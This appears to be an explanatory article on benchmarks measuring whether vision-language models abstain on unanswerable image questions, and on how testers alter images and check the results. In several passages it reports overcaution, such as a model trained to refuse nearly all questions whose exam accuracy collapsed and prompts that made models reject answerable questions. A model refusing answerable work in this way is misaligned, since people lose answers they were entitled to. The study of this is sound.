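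Overall accuracy says little about the skill in question, because a model that never chose "none of the above" could still score 85 percent. Tong and colleagues therefore report how often a model chooses it when it is right (hits) and when it is wrong (false alarms). Their humility score is the average of the hit rate and 100 percent minus the false-alarm rate. Always choosing the option and never choosing it both score 50. These are five of the 27 models:

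| Model | Right when a listed option was right | Hits | False alarms | Humility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 52% | 5% | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 52% | 5% | 74 |
| Cambrian-8B | 54% | 65% | 29% | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 38% | 3% | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83% | 35% | 2% | 67 |

Of the 27 models, Qwen3-VL-235B was the best at picking the correct option when there was one, but it failed to recognize about two-thirds of the questions that had none. Cambrian-8B correctly identified the most questions with no correct option, but largely because it chose "none of the above" so often.

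The humility score does not fully correct for that habit. A better measure for the purpose is sensitivity, *d*′, from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Under the theory's assumptions, a model that merely becomes more willing to choose the option raises both rates and leaves *d*′ unchanged. Cambrian-8B has a *d*′ of 0.96. The published rates for GPT-5 give about 1.57, so it separates the two kinds of question much better than its nearly equal humility score suggests.

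Tong and colleagues used *d*′ to evaluate a common remedy, telling 20 open models to be highly cautious and to choose "none of the above" when in doubt. Hits rose from 26 to 37 percent on average and the humility score from 60 to 63, but false alarms doubled to 11 percent and *d*′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02. The instruction made the models more likely to reject the options but no better at telling when they should.

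In another variant, the researchers replaced every photograph with the same square of random gray noise. On average, the 20 open models chose "none of the above" for only 54 percent of the questions, and for 66 percent when told to rely strictly on the image. Without that instruction, individual models ranged from 13 to 91 percent. Qwen2.5-VL answered "grey" when asked about the color of the sky. Tong and colleagues call "none of the above" the only defensible choice here, which is true if it means that the image supports none of the options. A model that read it as saying the sky was none of the listed colors would have had no good option, because the list did not include "cannot tell".

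For comparison, five people with university degrees each answered 100 questions, 50 of them taken unchanged from the test. On those 50, people chose "none of the above" in 67.5 percent of the cases where it was right, compared with 52.5 percent for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. When one of the other options was right, people chose it 68 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human lead in rejecting options rests on few answers. Each person saw eight such questions, so the two rates amount to 27 and 21 out of 40.

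In the other 50 questions, a larger sample, the researchers had replaced the correct option with a wrong one, and people chose "none of the above" 62 percent of the time. The open models averaged 24 percent on a slightly easier version with one fewer wrong option, although the best of them, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, reached 61 percent. The researchers did not run the large commercial models on these questions, so the result doesn't show that people still do better than the best systems. People's scores also suggest that some questions are hard to settle. On 25 unchanged questions that all five people answered, the majority agreed with the official answer 21 times.

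### MM-SAP and MoHoBench

An older test, MM-SAP, used a refusal option to measure what its makers called self-awareness. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *MM-SAP*, divided what a model can perceive into things it knows and things it doesn't, and asked whether it could tell which was which. Their 1,150 questions fall into three sets:

- 400 questions about basic features such as color, where only the right answer earns a point.
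- 350 questions that require recognizing something, such as a landmark or a brand, where either the right answer or a justified refusal earns a point.
- 400 questions that the image cannot answer, where only a refusal earns a point. They ask about absent objects, background facts, earlier or later events, hidden details, sounds and smells, and quantities that nobody could count.

The researchers tested whether a refusal to name a landmark was justified by removing the refusal option and making the model choose. If it then chose correctly, they concluded that it had known the answer and gave it no credit for refusing. GPT-4V chose correctly on 26 percent of the recognition questions it had refused, about the same as blind guessing among four options, so nearly all of its refusals were probably justified. InfMLLM-7B, a small open model, chose correctly on 42 percent of those it had refused.

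The total score adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share properly refused. Qwen-VL-Max scored highest, at about 75 percent (50 correct plus 26 refused, both rounded), ahead of GPT-4V at 72 (41 plus 31). GPT-4V was better at refusing, declining 77 percent of the questions that could not be answered from the image. No open model reached 40 percent. *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same scoring to questions about blur, lighting and similar qualities. The 15 models it tested on single images earned at most 7 percentage points from refusals.

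Adding the two shares was a weakness, because a model could score fairly well by refusing every question. It would earn all 400 points for the questions without an answer, plus a point for each recognition question it would have got wrong. A model with LLaVA-7B's knowledge would score about 51 percent this way, while LLaVA-7B itself scored 44.5 percent by trying to answer.

MoHoBench (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is about ten times larger and consists entirely of unanswerable questions. Four models wrote questions about photographs and computer-generated images, and the final set has 12,158 questions on 2,334 images. The examples come from a picture of elephants near water.

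| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on outside context | 3,122 | Why are the elephants gathering there now? |
| False premise | 2,623 | How do they keep warm in the snow? |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene suggest that all living things are connected? |
| Vague | 2,430 | What color is the thing behind them? |

A language model classified each reply as a refusal or not, matching human judges 91 percent of the time. The average refusal rate across 28 models was 21.3 percent. Llama-3.2-90B had the highest rate, at 55.3 percent, and QVQ-72B had the lowest, at 7.4 percent, so size alone does not explain the differences.

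The average is low partly because of how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. They ran five strong models from the 28 on all the candidates and kept a question only if at least three of them tried to answer it. In that first run, those five models could therefore have refused at most 40 percent of the kept questions on average. MoHoBench is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but its refusal rates do not estimate how often models fabricate answers in ordinary use.

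A refusal may also not always be the best reply. Someone who asks whether a photograph suggests that all living things are connected may well want an opinion. Most models refused fewer than 5 percent of the subjective questions, and the researchers count this as a shortcoming, though the judge did accept indirect refusals, such as calling the question philosophical, as long as the model gave no definite answer. For a test of unsupported claims, it would be safer to report the subjective questions separately.

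### The model that always abstains

The main objection to such tests is that a model can get full marks on unanswerable questions by abstaining every time. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of good and bad replies to make it refuse unanswerable questions. In one run, its refusal rate on those questions rose from 30 to 99.9 percent, but its accuracy on MMMU, a college-level exam with pictures, fell from 51 to 17. With another training method, the refusal rate was 98.5 percent and the MMMU score stayed at 51. Refusal rates alone would not have shown which model was still useful.

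A prompt can have the same effect. Hasanov and colleagues instructed LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B to abstain when the evidence was insufficient and tested it on UNK-VQA, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about images. Correct abstentions rose from 33 to 94 percent, but correct answers to answerable questions fell from 38 to 6 percent.

The solution is to give every unanswerable item an answerable twin and score the two together. For example, model X might abstain on 60 percent of the unanswerable items and 55 percent of their twins, while model Y abstains on 50 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

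| Measure | X | Y | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable items | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Abstains on answerable twins | 55% | 5% | 100% |
| Difference | 5 points | 45 points | 0 points |
| Average of correct abstentions and attempted twins | 52.5% | 72.5% | 50% |

On the unanswerable items alone, X scores higher than Y, and the model that always abstains scores highest. The paired measures reverse that order. X abstains nearly as often when the evidence is present as when it is missing.

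Counting whole pairs gives the same result. A pair counts as a success only if the model abstains on the unanswerable item and attempts its twin. X attempts 45 percent of the twins, so it can succeed on at most 45 percent of pairs. Y answers 50 percent of the unanswerable items and abstains on 5 percent of the twins, so it fails on at most 55 percent of pairs and succeeds on at least 45 percent. X therefore cannot score higher than Y, whichever items each model gets wrong.

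However harmful made-up answers are, either Y or a model that always abstains does better than X. This assumes a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary abstention and *L* for an unfounded answer, equal numbers of both kinds of item, and no wrong answers to the twins. The penalty per pair is then 0.40*L* + 0.55 for X and 0.50*L* + 0.05 for Y, so X does better than Y only when *L* is above 5. But a model that always abstains has a penalty of just 1 per pair, which is lower than X's whenever *L* is above about 1.1.

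Dual accuracy requires a correct answer to the original item, not just an attempt, so it also falls when a model reads pictures badly. To separate this fault from a failure to reject unanswerable questions, a tester can divide dual accuracy by accuracy on the original items. This gives the share of correctly answered items whose altered version the model also rejected. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B without any remedy, the share was 30 percent with the right option deleted, 47 percent with unrelated options and 70 percent with an unrelated image.

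Paired figures also show whether changing the prompt helped. He and Chen found that three commercial models abstained on 16 percent of unanswerable questions when simply asked them, and judged 95 percent unanswerable when prompted to decide whether they could be answered. On answerable questions, the figures were 2 and 32 percent. The gap between the two kinds of question grew from 14 to 63 points, so the models had become much better at separating them, although they now rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. The models in HumbleBench that were told to be cautious did not improve in this way.

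### Wording that gives the answer away

A model can also pass by detecting unanswerable questions from their text alone. He and Chen checked for this by training a small classifier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of each question and its options, without the image. On MM-UPD, the classifier identified unanswerable items with 90 percent accuracy, and with nearly 100 percent for one kind, probably the kind with unrelated options, which a reader can spot without the image. On UNK-VQA, it reached only 54 percent, little better than chance.

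For their test, VAD-R, He and Chen used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. Of 30,386 machine-written candidates, 8,357 remained, including 4,066 meant to be unanswerable. Another model then compared those 4,066 with their photographs and accepted only 926 as unanswerable. Without such a check, testers may penalize models for correctly answering questions that do have an answer. Zhu and colleagues had people review 100 of the questions that remained after filtering, which is too few to find most of the bad items in a set of 12,158.

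The simplest protection against telltale wording is to use the same question and options for both twins and change only the image. Someone who sees only the text then can't tell the twins apart. This requires one picture with the evidence and one without it, and testers usually make one from the other. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives the unanswerable items in its test, MM-AQA, from answerable ones in this way.

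## Making unanswerable items by altering images

A tester makes an unanswerable item from an ordinary photograph by removing the evidence for the answer and leaving everything else unchanged. Removing too little leaves the question answerable, while removing too much damages the picture so obviously that a model can abstain without looking for the evidence.

### The steps in order

1. Choose a question that has one clear answer and that nobody can answer without the picture.
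2. Find every part of the picture from which a viewer could work out the answer.
3. Choose an alteration that removes those parts and as little else as possible.
4. Make the altered copy.
5. Check that people can answer the question from the original but not from the copy.
6. Keep the original, with the same question, as the answerable twin.

Yes/no questions are poor source questions for unanswerable items. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) left them out of *UNK-VQA* because an alteration often just reverses the answer. For example, erasing the refrigerator from a picture of a kitchen changes the answer to "Is there a refrigerator?" from yes to no, but the question is still answerable.

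Many benchmark questions can be answered without their images. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models on questions from twelve benchmarks with the images removed, and the models still got 34 to 38 percent right. If a model can answer a question from the text alone, hiding the evidence in the image does not make the question unanswerable.

Software can help find the evidence. Text-recognition programs return each piece of writing in a picture with its coordinates, and segmentation programs outline whatever object a phrase names. But the same evidence may appear twice, or a viewer could infer it from what remains. If a tester covered the word "Saturday" on the shop sign, a viewer could still tell which line it was from the order of the days.

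Altering an image at random is much less reliable. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* divided each image into 64 squares and turned 25, then 50, then 75 percent of them gray. Depending on the model, between 48 and 65 percent of the answers stayed the same throughout. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random 75 percent of the vectors that represent the image inside two small models, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3 percent. The models may not have been using the images, or the remaining quarter may still have shown enough to answer the questions. The tester cannot tell which, so a random alteration does not establish that a question has become unanswerable.

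### What each alteration removes and leaves behind

*VB* lists ordinary reasons why a question may be unanswerable from a photograph: the evidence is hidden, out of frame, too small or too dark. Masking, cropping, blurring and darkening an image imitate these conditions.

| Alteration | What it removes | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Everything under the covered area | A flat block with sharp edges |
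| Cropping | Everything beyond the cut | Sometimes none, sometimes an object cut in half |
| Blurring | Fine detail such as lettering, but not color or rough shape | A soft patch |
| Darkening | Visible contrast | An obviously dark picture |
| Noise | Very little, unless it is heavy | Grain over the whole picture |
| Repainting | The object and any sign that something covers it | Usually little, sometimes smears or odd textures |
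| Contradictory text | Nothing | The added text |

A darkened image can look black to a person but still contain the information needed to answer the question. One version of darkening divides every pixel value by 15, which reduces the brightness range from 0–255 to 0–17. Black letters on a white sign then still differ from their background by up to 17 steps. Because a model processes the pixel values, a tester should brighten the darkened copy and check that the lettering does not reappear.

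Adding noise is an even weaker way to make an item unanswerable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) added moderate noise to charts from scientific papers and scored models' descriptions of them out of 100. GPT-5.2's score went from 91.6 to 91.3 with noise, but fell to 81.7 when they blurred a single label that the rest of the chart did not reveal.

Adding contradictory text differs from the other alterations because it leaves the evidence in place. MM-AQA adds a false note to a document and counts abstaining as correct. Oamen and colleagues make nearly the same alteration, putting two or three false claims into a chart's caption, but they give credit for following the chart. Their scoring is easier to defend when the chart is legible, since a reader can see that the caption is wrong. Abstaining is the better reply only if nothing indicates which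 source to trust.

Traces of editing matter because a model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a gray block. He and Chen tested for this by giving a small classifier Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representation of each image without the question. On TUBench, which includes tables with blanked-out cells, the classifier identified one type of unanswerable item with over 99 percent accuracy. On UNK-VQA, its accuracy was only 53 percent, although many of the images contain black patches. This is probably because UNK-VQA's answerable items also come from altered pictures and questions, so a patch does not show whether an item is answerable.

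He and Chen's own test avoids traces of editing by using unedited photographs, but it loses the close match between answerable and unanswerable images that differ only in the evidence. A tester who wants to keep that match can make the same kind of edit to the answerable image, in a way that leaves the evidence intact.

### Two versions of the shop door

For the masked version, the tester runs text recognition on the photograph and finds the box around "11 to 4" on the Sunday line. The tester then covers the hours with a gray rectangle slightly larger than the box, so that no edge of a digit shows. The word "Sunday" can stay visible to show that the sign gives Sunday hours. Finally, the tester checks whether the same hours appear elsewhere in the photograph, such as on a sticker in the window.

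In a repainted version, a program fills the whole Sunday line with the sign's background color. There is no gray block, and the sign now lists hours only for Monday to Friday and for Saturday. Many customers would conclude that the shop is closed on Sundays, and a model could reasonably infer the same, so the alteration has replaced one answer with another.

Erasing only the "4" avoids this. The line then reads "Sunday 11 to", so the shop evidently opens on Sundays, but the closing time is missing. A tester therefore has to read the altered picture as someone who never saw the original would.

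### How MM-AQA builds its items

*Knowing When Not to Answer*, which researchers at the software company ServiceNow released in April 2026, automates most of these steps. Its test, MM-AQA, has 2,079 items, of which 942 are unanswerable. It draws on two existing benchmarks, taking 553 items from MMMU, the college-level exam with pictures, and 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about long documents such as financial reports. The MMMU part covers ten subjects in science, engineering and medicine.

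The researchers wrote 22 alterations, 13 for MMMU and 9 for the documents. To choose among them, a language model first judges how far each MMMU question depends on its image:

- Decorative: the image only illustrates the question.
- Partial: the image helps, but the text is enough.
- Essential: the image contains information that the text lacks.
- Exclusive: the question rests entirely on the image.

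A program alters the image only for essential and exclusive questions and rewrites the wording of the others. For example, one question gives the length and speed of a sliding ladder in words, so it could still be answered with the drawing hidden. The rewritten version refers to a second image that does not exist and to a ladder that changes length. For the documents, keyword rules sort questions into seven types, so a question asking for a total tends to get pages with missing or changed numbers.

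A model then tries to answer each altered item. If it answers with medium or high confidence, the program tries up to three other alterations. Two models then judge the item independently, without seeing the original. If both call it unanswerable, the program keeps it. If both answer it and justify their answers, the program rejects it and tries again, up to five times. If they disagree, a person decides.

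The researchers discarded 12 percent of the MMMU items and 17 percent of the document items. Documents with changed numbers failed most often, at 22 percent, because small changes still let a reader work out the answer from context. Three experts reviewed a sample of 200 items from each part and confirmed the label on 98 percent of those marked unanswerable.

The two checking models come from the same families as the models tested, which the paper lists as a limitation. The filter cannot distinguish items that still have an answer from items that both models wrongly judge answerable, so it discards both. This removes the items most likely to mislead related models, so MM-AQA may overstate how often those models abstain. MoHoBench did the opposite and kept only questions that most of its checking models tried to answer, so abstention rates from the two tests are not comparable.

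Another weakness is that the program places many masks and crops at random. One alteration removes half of the picture, starting from a randomly chosen edge. Almost any point in the picture is removed by only two of the four possible cuts, so a small detail survives half the time. The later checks then have to catch every item whose evidence is still there.

### How models did on the MMMU part

The standard prompt asks for a careful answer and does not mention abstaining. The strongly worded prompt warns that any wrong answer could have extreme consequences and that the user will go to prison for building a poor system, and it tells the model to reply "I Don't Know" if unsure.

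The researchers also tried multi-agent set-ups, in which one copy of a model proposes an answer and a second, the verifier, either approves it or replaces it with "I Don't Know". The table gives percentages of the 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable items. The middle column comes from the paper's overall abstention rates.

| Set-up and prompt | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
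|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 60.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong | 59.7 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with verifier, standard | 38.2 | 50 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, standard | 68.3 | 1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, strong | 61.8 | 11 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 with verifier, standard | 53.6 | 22 | 61.7 |

(The paper's text at one point defines a "false negative" as abstaining on an unanswerable item. Its formulas work only if the term means abstaining on an answerable one, and the table follows the formulas.)

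Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 3 of the 253 unanswerable items. The strong prompt raised the abstention rate to 41.7 percent and lowered accuracy by only one point, so the model could distinguish many of these items from answerable ones. But the strong prompt both offers the option of abstaining and adds threats, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Claude did better with a calmer instruction to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before answering. It then abstained on 62.8 percent of the unanswerable items and answered 64.3 percent of the answerable ones correctly.

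Adding a verifier produced far more abstentions, many of them on answerable questions. This is partly by design, because the verifier's instructions rank approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. With Claude, right answers to answerable questions fell by about 22 points and wrong ones by about 27. On those questions alone, the verifier improves the overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.8 times the credit for a right one. Letting the copies exchange up to three rounds of comments did not help Claude, which then abstained on 77.8 percent of the unanswerable items with almost the same accuracy.

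### The gap to the human estimate

To rank the systems, the paper adapts the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for random abstention. Let *R* be the number of right answers, *U* the abstentions on unanswerable items and *A* the abstentions on answerable ones. *W* counts every wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable item. The score is

(*R* × *U* − *W* × *A*) ÷ √((*R* + *W*)(*R* + *A*)(*U* + *W*)(*U* + *A*)).

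Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own had the best average score over both parts of the test, 0.34, compared with an estimated 0.83 for human experts. Nobody gave the test to people, so the researchers assumed that experts would correctly answer 78.9 percent of the answerable MMMU questions and 90 percent of the document questions, never abstain on an answerable question, and abstain on 98.5 percent of the unanswerable ones. These assumptions give a gap of 0.49, and other plausible values for accuracy on the MMMU questions put it between 0.45 and 0.53. The claim that people are better at abstaining depends most on the 98.5 percent figure, which is a guess.

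The score also combines the ability to answer correctly with the ability to abstain when required, so separate percentages for each are more informative. An expert who abstained exactly when required, but answered 78.9 percent of the answerable MMMU questions correctly, would score only 0.79 on that part. Qwen 2.5-32B-VL with a verifier never scored above zero on the MMMU part, yet under the standard prompt it abstained on 56 percent of the unanswerable items and about 29 percent of the answerable ones, so it did distinguish them to some extent.

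### Which alterations prompted abstention

*Knowing When Not to Answer* breaks down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

| Part | What the alteration does | Items | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Masks or crops the image | 80 | 26% |
| MMMU | Blurs, darkens or puts bars over the image | 60 | 43% |
| MMMU | Rewrites the question to allow several answers or to contradict itself | 48 | 46% |
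| MMMU | Rewrites the question to ask for something the image lacks | 65 | 79% |
| Documents | Adds a contradictory note | 85 | 38% |
| Documents | Asks about a period outside the document | 54 | 65% |
| Documents | Changes numbers or merges columns | 196 | 71% |
| Documents | Hides pages, figures or other evidence | 354 | 86% |

According to the paper, models abstain when the gap is obvious, as with a missing page, and try to reconstruct an answer when some evidence remains. This explanation fits most of the table. The figure for masks and crops may be low partly because a few of the pictures still contained the answer. Some "failures" on the contradictory notes may be correct readings of a page that the note did not change.

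Almost half of the unanswerable MMMU items have an altered question and an intact image. Claude abstained on about 65 percent of those, compared with 34 percent of the items with an altered image. A tester measuring how well a model notices missing visual evidence should use the 34 percent figure, because the wording of a rewritten question can itself suggest that something is wrong. The overall figure for this set-up, 47 percent, would overstate how well the model noticed missing visual evidence.

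### Repainted photographs

Repainting an image avoids the black blocks seen in MM-AQA's images. Chandu and colleagues used this method for part of CertainlyUncertain, the test for which they proposed confidence-weighted accuracy. About 40,500 of its 178,000 questions are paired with a repainted photograph. The rest use unaltered photographs, and for many of these GPT-4 wrote both an answerable and an unanswerable question from a caption.

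To make a repainted item, the researchers first identify an object worth asking about, using GPT-4 or existing labels. The segmentation program Grounded-SAM outlines the object, and the repainting program LaMa fills the outlined area to match its surroundings. For some of the photographs, GPT-4V then compares the two pictures and writes a question that can be answered only from the original. For the others, the researchers keep an existing question and change its answer to a reply such as "I don't know" or "There is no cat in the image."

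The outline or the repainting sometimes failed. Chandu and colleagues report that one of them checked about 6,000 of these test items by hand and found roughly 1,200 invalid. That is one in five, a higher rate than MM-AQA's automatic filter found. They did not check the much larger training set the same way, so it probably contains many questions with wrong labels.

Repainting also changes the skill the item measures. A mask over the cat hides whether a cat is there, but a repainted photograph shows an empty sofa, so a question about the cat's color has a false premise. CertainlyUncertain's grader treats "There is no cat" and "I don't know" as the same answer, so the score does not show whether a model saw that the cat was absent or merely declined to answer.

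In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask models directly about parts missing from an image. They used an image-editing model or an eraser tool to remove an expected part from a familiar object, such as the engines from an airplane, and people discarded failed or unnatural edits. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original pictures, all ten models called the part visible at least 93 percent of the time, so they could recognize the parts they were asked about.

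On the 118 edited pictures, the share of correct "not visible" answers ranged from 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were the milder answer "hard to see", while Qwen 3.5 Flash called the missing part clearly visible 52 percent of the time. The test is small, and its makers present it as a demonstration, not a ranking. It does show that a model can report a part that such objects usually have, even after a clean edit has removed it.

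### An early test of five alterations

UNK-VQA, from 2023, is a useful warning about assuming that an alteration works. Guo, Jiao and colleagues started from an existing collection of questions about photographs and applied five kinds of change:

- They replaced a noun in the question with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel".
- They negated the question.
- They swapped the photograph for a similar one without the relevant object.
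- They covered the relevant object with a black mask.
- They covered it with a patch copied from elsewhere in the picture.

More than 4,000 paid workers then judged the 10,000 resulting items. At least three people judged each item, and a majority vote decided its label. Masking the object made questions unanswerable more often than any other change, but many items still had an answer after each kind of change. Of those, 35.7 percent kept the original answer, and for another 43.6 percent the workers chose the answer that an image-reading model had given after the change. Altering an image can therefore leave the answer unchanged or replace it with a new one, instead of making the question unanswerable.

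The most common reason workers gave for calling a question unanswerable was that the question was unclear. This may be due more to clumsy rewording than to missing visual evidence.

### Blurred labels in scientific figures

SciFigBench, the test by Oamen and colleagues, removes much smaller pieces of evidence than MM-AQA. It uses 250 bar, line and pie charts from research papers. A text-recognition program finds the writing in each chart, and GPT-4o proposes labels to hide. Software matches each proposal to its place in the chart, lowers the contrast by blending that area toward gray, and blurs it heavily. People then confirm the choice or replace it.

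In 228 charts, the blurred label cannot be recovered from the rest of the chart (a dataset name, for example), so the correct response is to admit that the text is unreadable. In the other 215, the model should infer the label from what is still visible, such as the other numbers on an axis. A model that abstains at every blur therefore fails about half of the test.

In one chart with the label "Academic Funding" blurred, GPT-5.2 gave the label as "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the figure. When the model was asked directly about unrecoverable labels, its replies mentioned a problem in 8 percent of cases and gave a specific answer in 96 percent; some did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a problem in 71 percent of cases, and none of the other seven models exceeded 19 percent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had described the intact charts about equally well, so reading ability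 does not explain the gap between them.

Asking for a general description gave different results, with GPT-5.2 mentioning the unreadable label 23 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59 percent. A direct question may push some models toward answering, so a tester should choose the type of prompt that matches how people will use the system.

SciFigBench also provides a check on the blurring. When models named a specific label, they were right 5 to 14 percent of the time for unrecoverable labels and 14 to 66 percent for recoverable ones. If the first range had been as high as the second, models would have been able to work out the supposedly unrecoverable labels. The few right answers on those labels may be lucky guesses, or they may come from charts where the context revealed more than the reviewers noticed.

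## Checking that altered images test what they claim to

A model may abstain on the masked shop door because the Sunday hours are missing, or because it abstains on any photograph with a gray rectangle. If it answers "4 pm", it may have guessed, memorized the photograph, or found the hours somewhere the tester overlooked. The reply alone does not show which, so the tester has to check for each possibility.

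| Threat | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is still recoverable | Models give the original answer more often than guessing would explain | Ask without the image, and have people try the altered copy |
| The model has memorized the original | The old answer persists when the image contradicts it | Change the evidence to support a new answer, or use unpublished photographs |
| The model reacts to the edit | Abstentions also rise when the edit hides nothing relevant | Make an equal edit elsewhere |
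| The strength of the blur or noise is arbitrary | Results depend on the chosen level | Use several levels and ask people at each |
| Users never send such images | Models rank differently on users' own poor photographs | Add photographs that are unanswerable without any editing |
| The grader miscounts abstentions | The count changes with the grader | Label a sample of replies by hand |

### Five versions of one question

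Asking the same question under five conditions covers the first three threats. The question is "According to this sign, when does it close on Sunday?", and each condition gets its own conversation.

| Condition | What the model receives | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The original photograph | "4 pm." |
| Relevant region altered | A gray rectangle over the Sunday hours | "Something covers the Sunday hours." |
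| Irrelevant region altered | The same rectangle over the Saturday hours | "4 pm." |
| Blank image | A plain gray picture of the same size | "The image is blank." |
| Question alone | No picture | "There is no image." |

The irrelevant rectangle belongs on the Saturday line, and not on the wall beside the door, because it should hide the same kind of content as the relevant one. The replies then form a pattern:

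| Intact | Sunday covered | Saturday covered | Blank | Question alone | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | Abstains | 4 pm | Abstains | Abstains | The model tracks the evidence |
| 4 pm | 5 pm | 4 pm | Abstains | Abstains | It notices a missing picture but not a missing detail |
| 4 pm | 5 pm | 4 pm | 5 pm | 5 pm | It fills any gap with a typical closing time |
| 4 pm | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | It reacts to the rectangle |
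| 4 pm | 4 pm | 4 pm | Abstains | Abstains | The masked photo still gives the answer away, or the model recognizes the photo |
| 4 pm | 4 pm | 4 pm | 4 pm | 4 pm | The answer comes from memory or from the question |
| Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | It cannot read the sign, or it always abstains |

A model may happen to guess "4 pm" on a single photograph, so the tester compares rates across many. Suppose a model abstains on 5 percent of 200 photographs when they are intact, 25 percent when a rectangle covers something irrelevant, and 70 percent when it covers the hours. The rectangle accounts for about 20 points of the rise and the missing hours for about 45, with a margin of error of about 9 points on the second figure. Without the irrelevant rectangle, the tester would have attributed all 65 points to the missing hours.

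In the last condition, the tester should not mention that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the accompanying images. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they simply asked the question. A tester who mentions the missing image will therefore underestimate how much the text of the questions reveals about the answers.

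A blank picture is also easy to spot, so some testers add a picture of the wrong thing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. Before special training, the models treated 45 to 88 percent of the invalid images as valid. Training them to decline eliminated the errors on black images, and most of the remaining errors were on wrong images from the same field. For the shop door, the wrong picture would have to be a door without opening hours, because another shop's sign would supply a different answer.

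### Answers that survive the alteration

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that is luck, since a model that normally scores 65 percent on a test with five options would keep almost a third of its score by guessing blindly. But luck cannot explain the rest. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the public questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on unseen questions, so it must have learned patterns in the wording.

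*MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 67 percent on AI2D, the test about diagrams, and 51 percent on the college-level MMMU. Questions can be written to depend more on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40 to 69 percent of the basic questions with the image and only 5 to 9 percent without it.

The usual remedy is to run models without images and drop the questions they get right, as *DatBench* (2026) does with 27 models. This can remove too many questions. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed 74 percent of MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options. Three models guessing independently would have removed 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). The filter also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy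 test with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. It is safer to ask each question several times without the image, as *MMGist* does with eight replies per item, and drop only those that models consistently get right.

For an altered item, it is most useful to compare models' answers when they see the masked photograph with their answers when they get the question alone. If they answer "4 pm" 12 percent of the time without a picture and 30 percent of the time with the masked one, the masked picture still contains a clue to the answer.

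Memorization is harder to detect because a model may recognize a famous test photograph from the parts left visible. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that models had learned something about the datasets in training. Editing the evidence to support a new answer, as *HallusionBench* does, also helps detect memorization. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) also keeps the image's composition and makes the new question no harder, so that difficulty cannot explain a failure. For the shop door, the tester could edit the image so that the Sunday closing time reads 3 pm. Taking new photographs prevents the problem for as long as they stay private.

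### Reactions to the edit itself

Including a mask over an irrelevant region for comparison can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) covered the regions annotators marked as important in 1,611 images, then random regions elsewhere, and measured how often the final answer changed.

| Model | Important region covered | Other region covered | Difference |
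|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 76% | 55% | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 27% | 32 points |

Going by the differences between the columns, Gemini 1.5 Flash depends most on the important regions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B least, which is the reverse of the order in the first column alone. These models are old, and the figures are inflated because a program counted an answer as changed whenever its wording was less than 90 percent similar to the original. Both columns share that fault, so the differences are more trustworthy than the raw rates.

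A mask can also add false evidence. One image shows a boy on a sofa looking at a panda with a laptop. When a black rectangle covered the panda, a model mistook the rectangle for a television and concluded that the boy was watching it.

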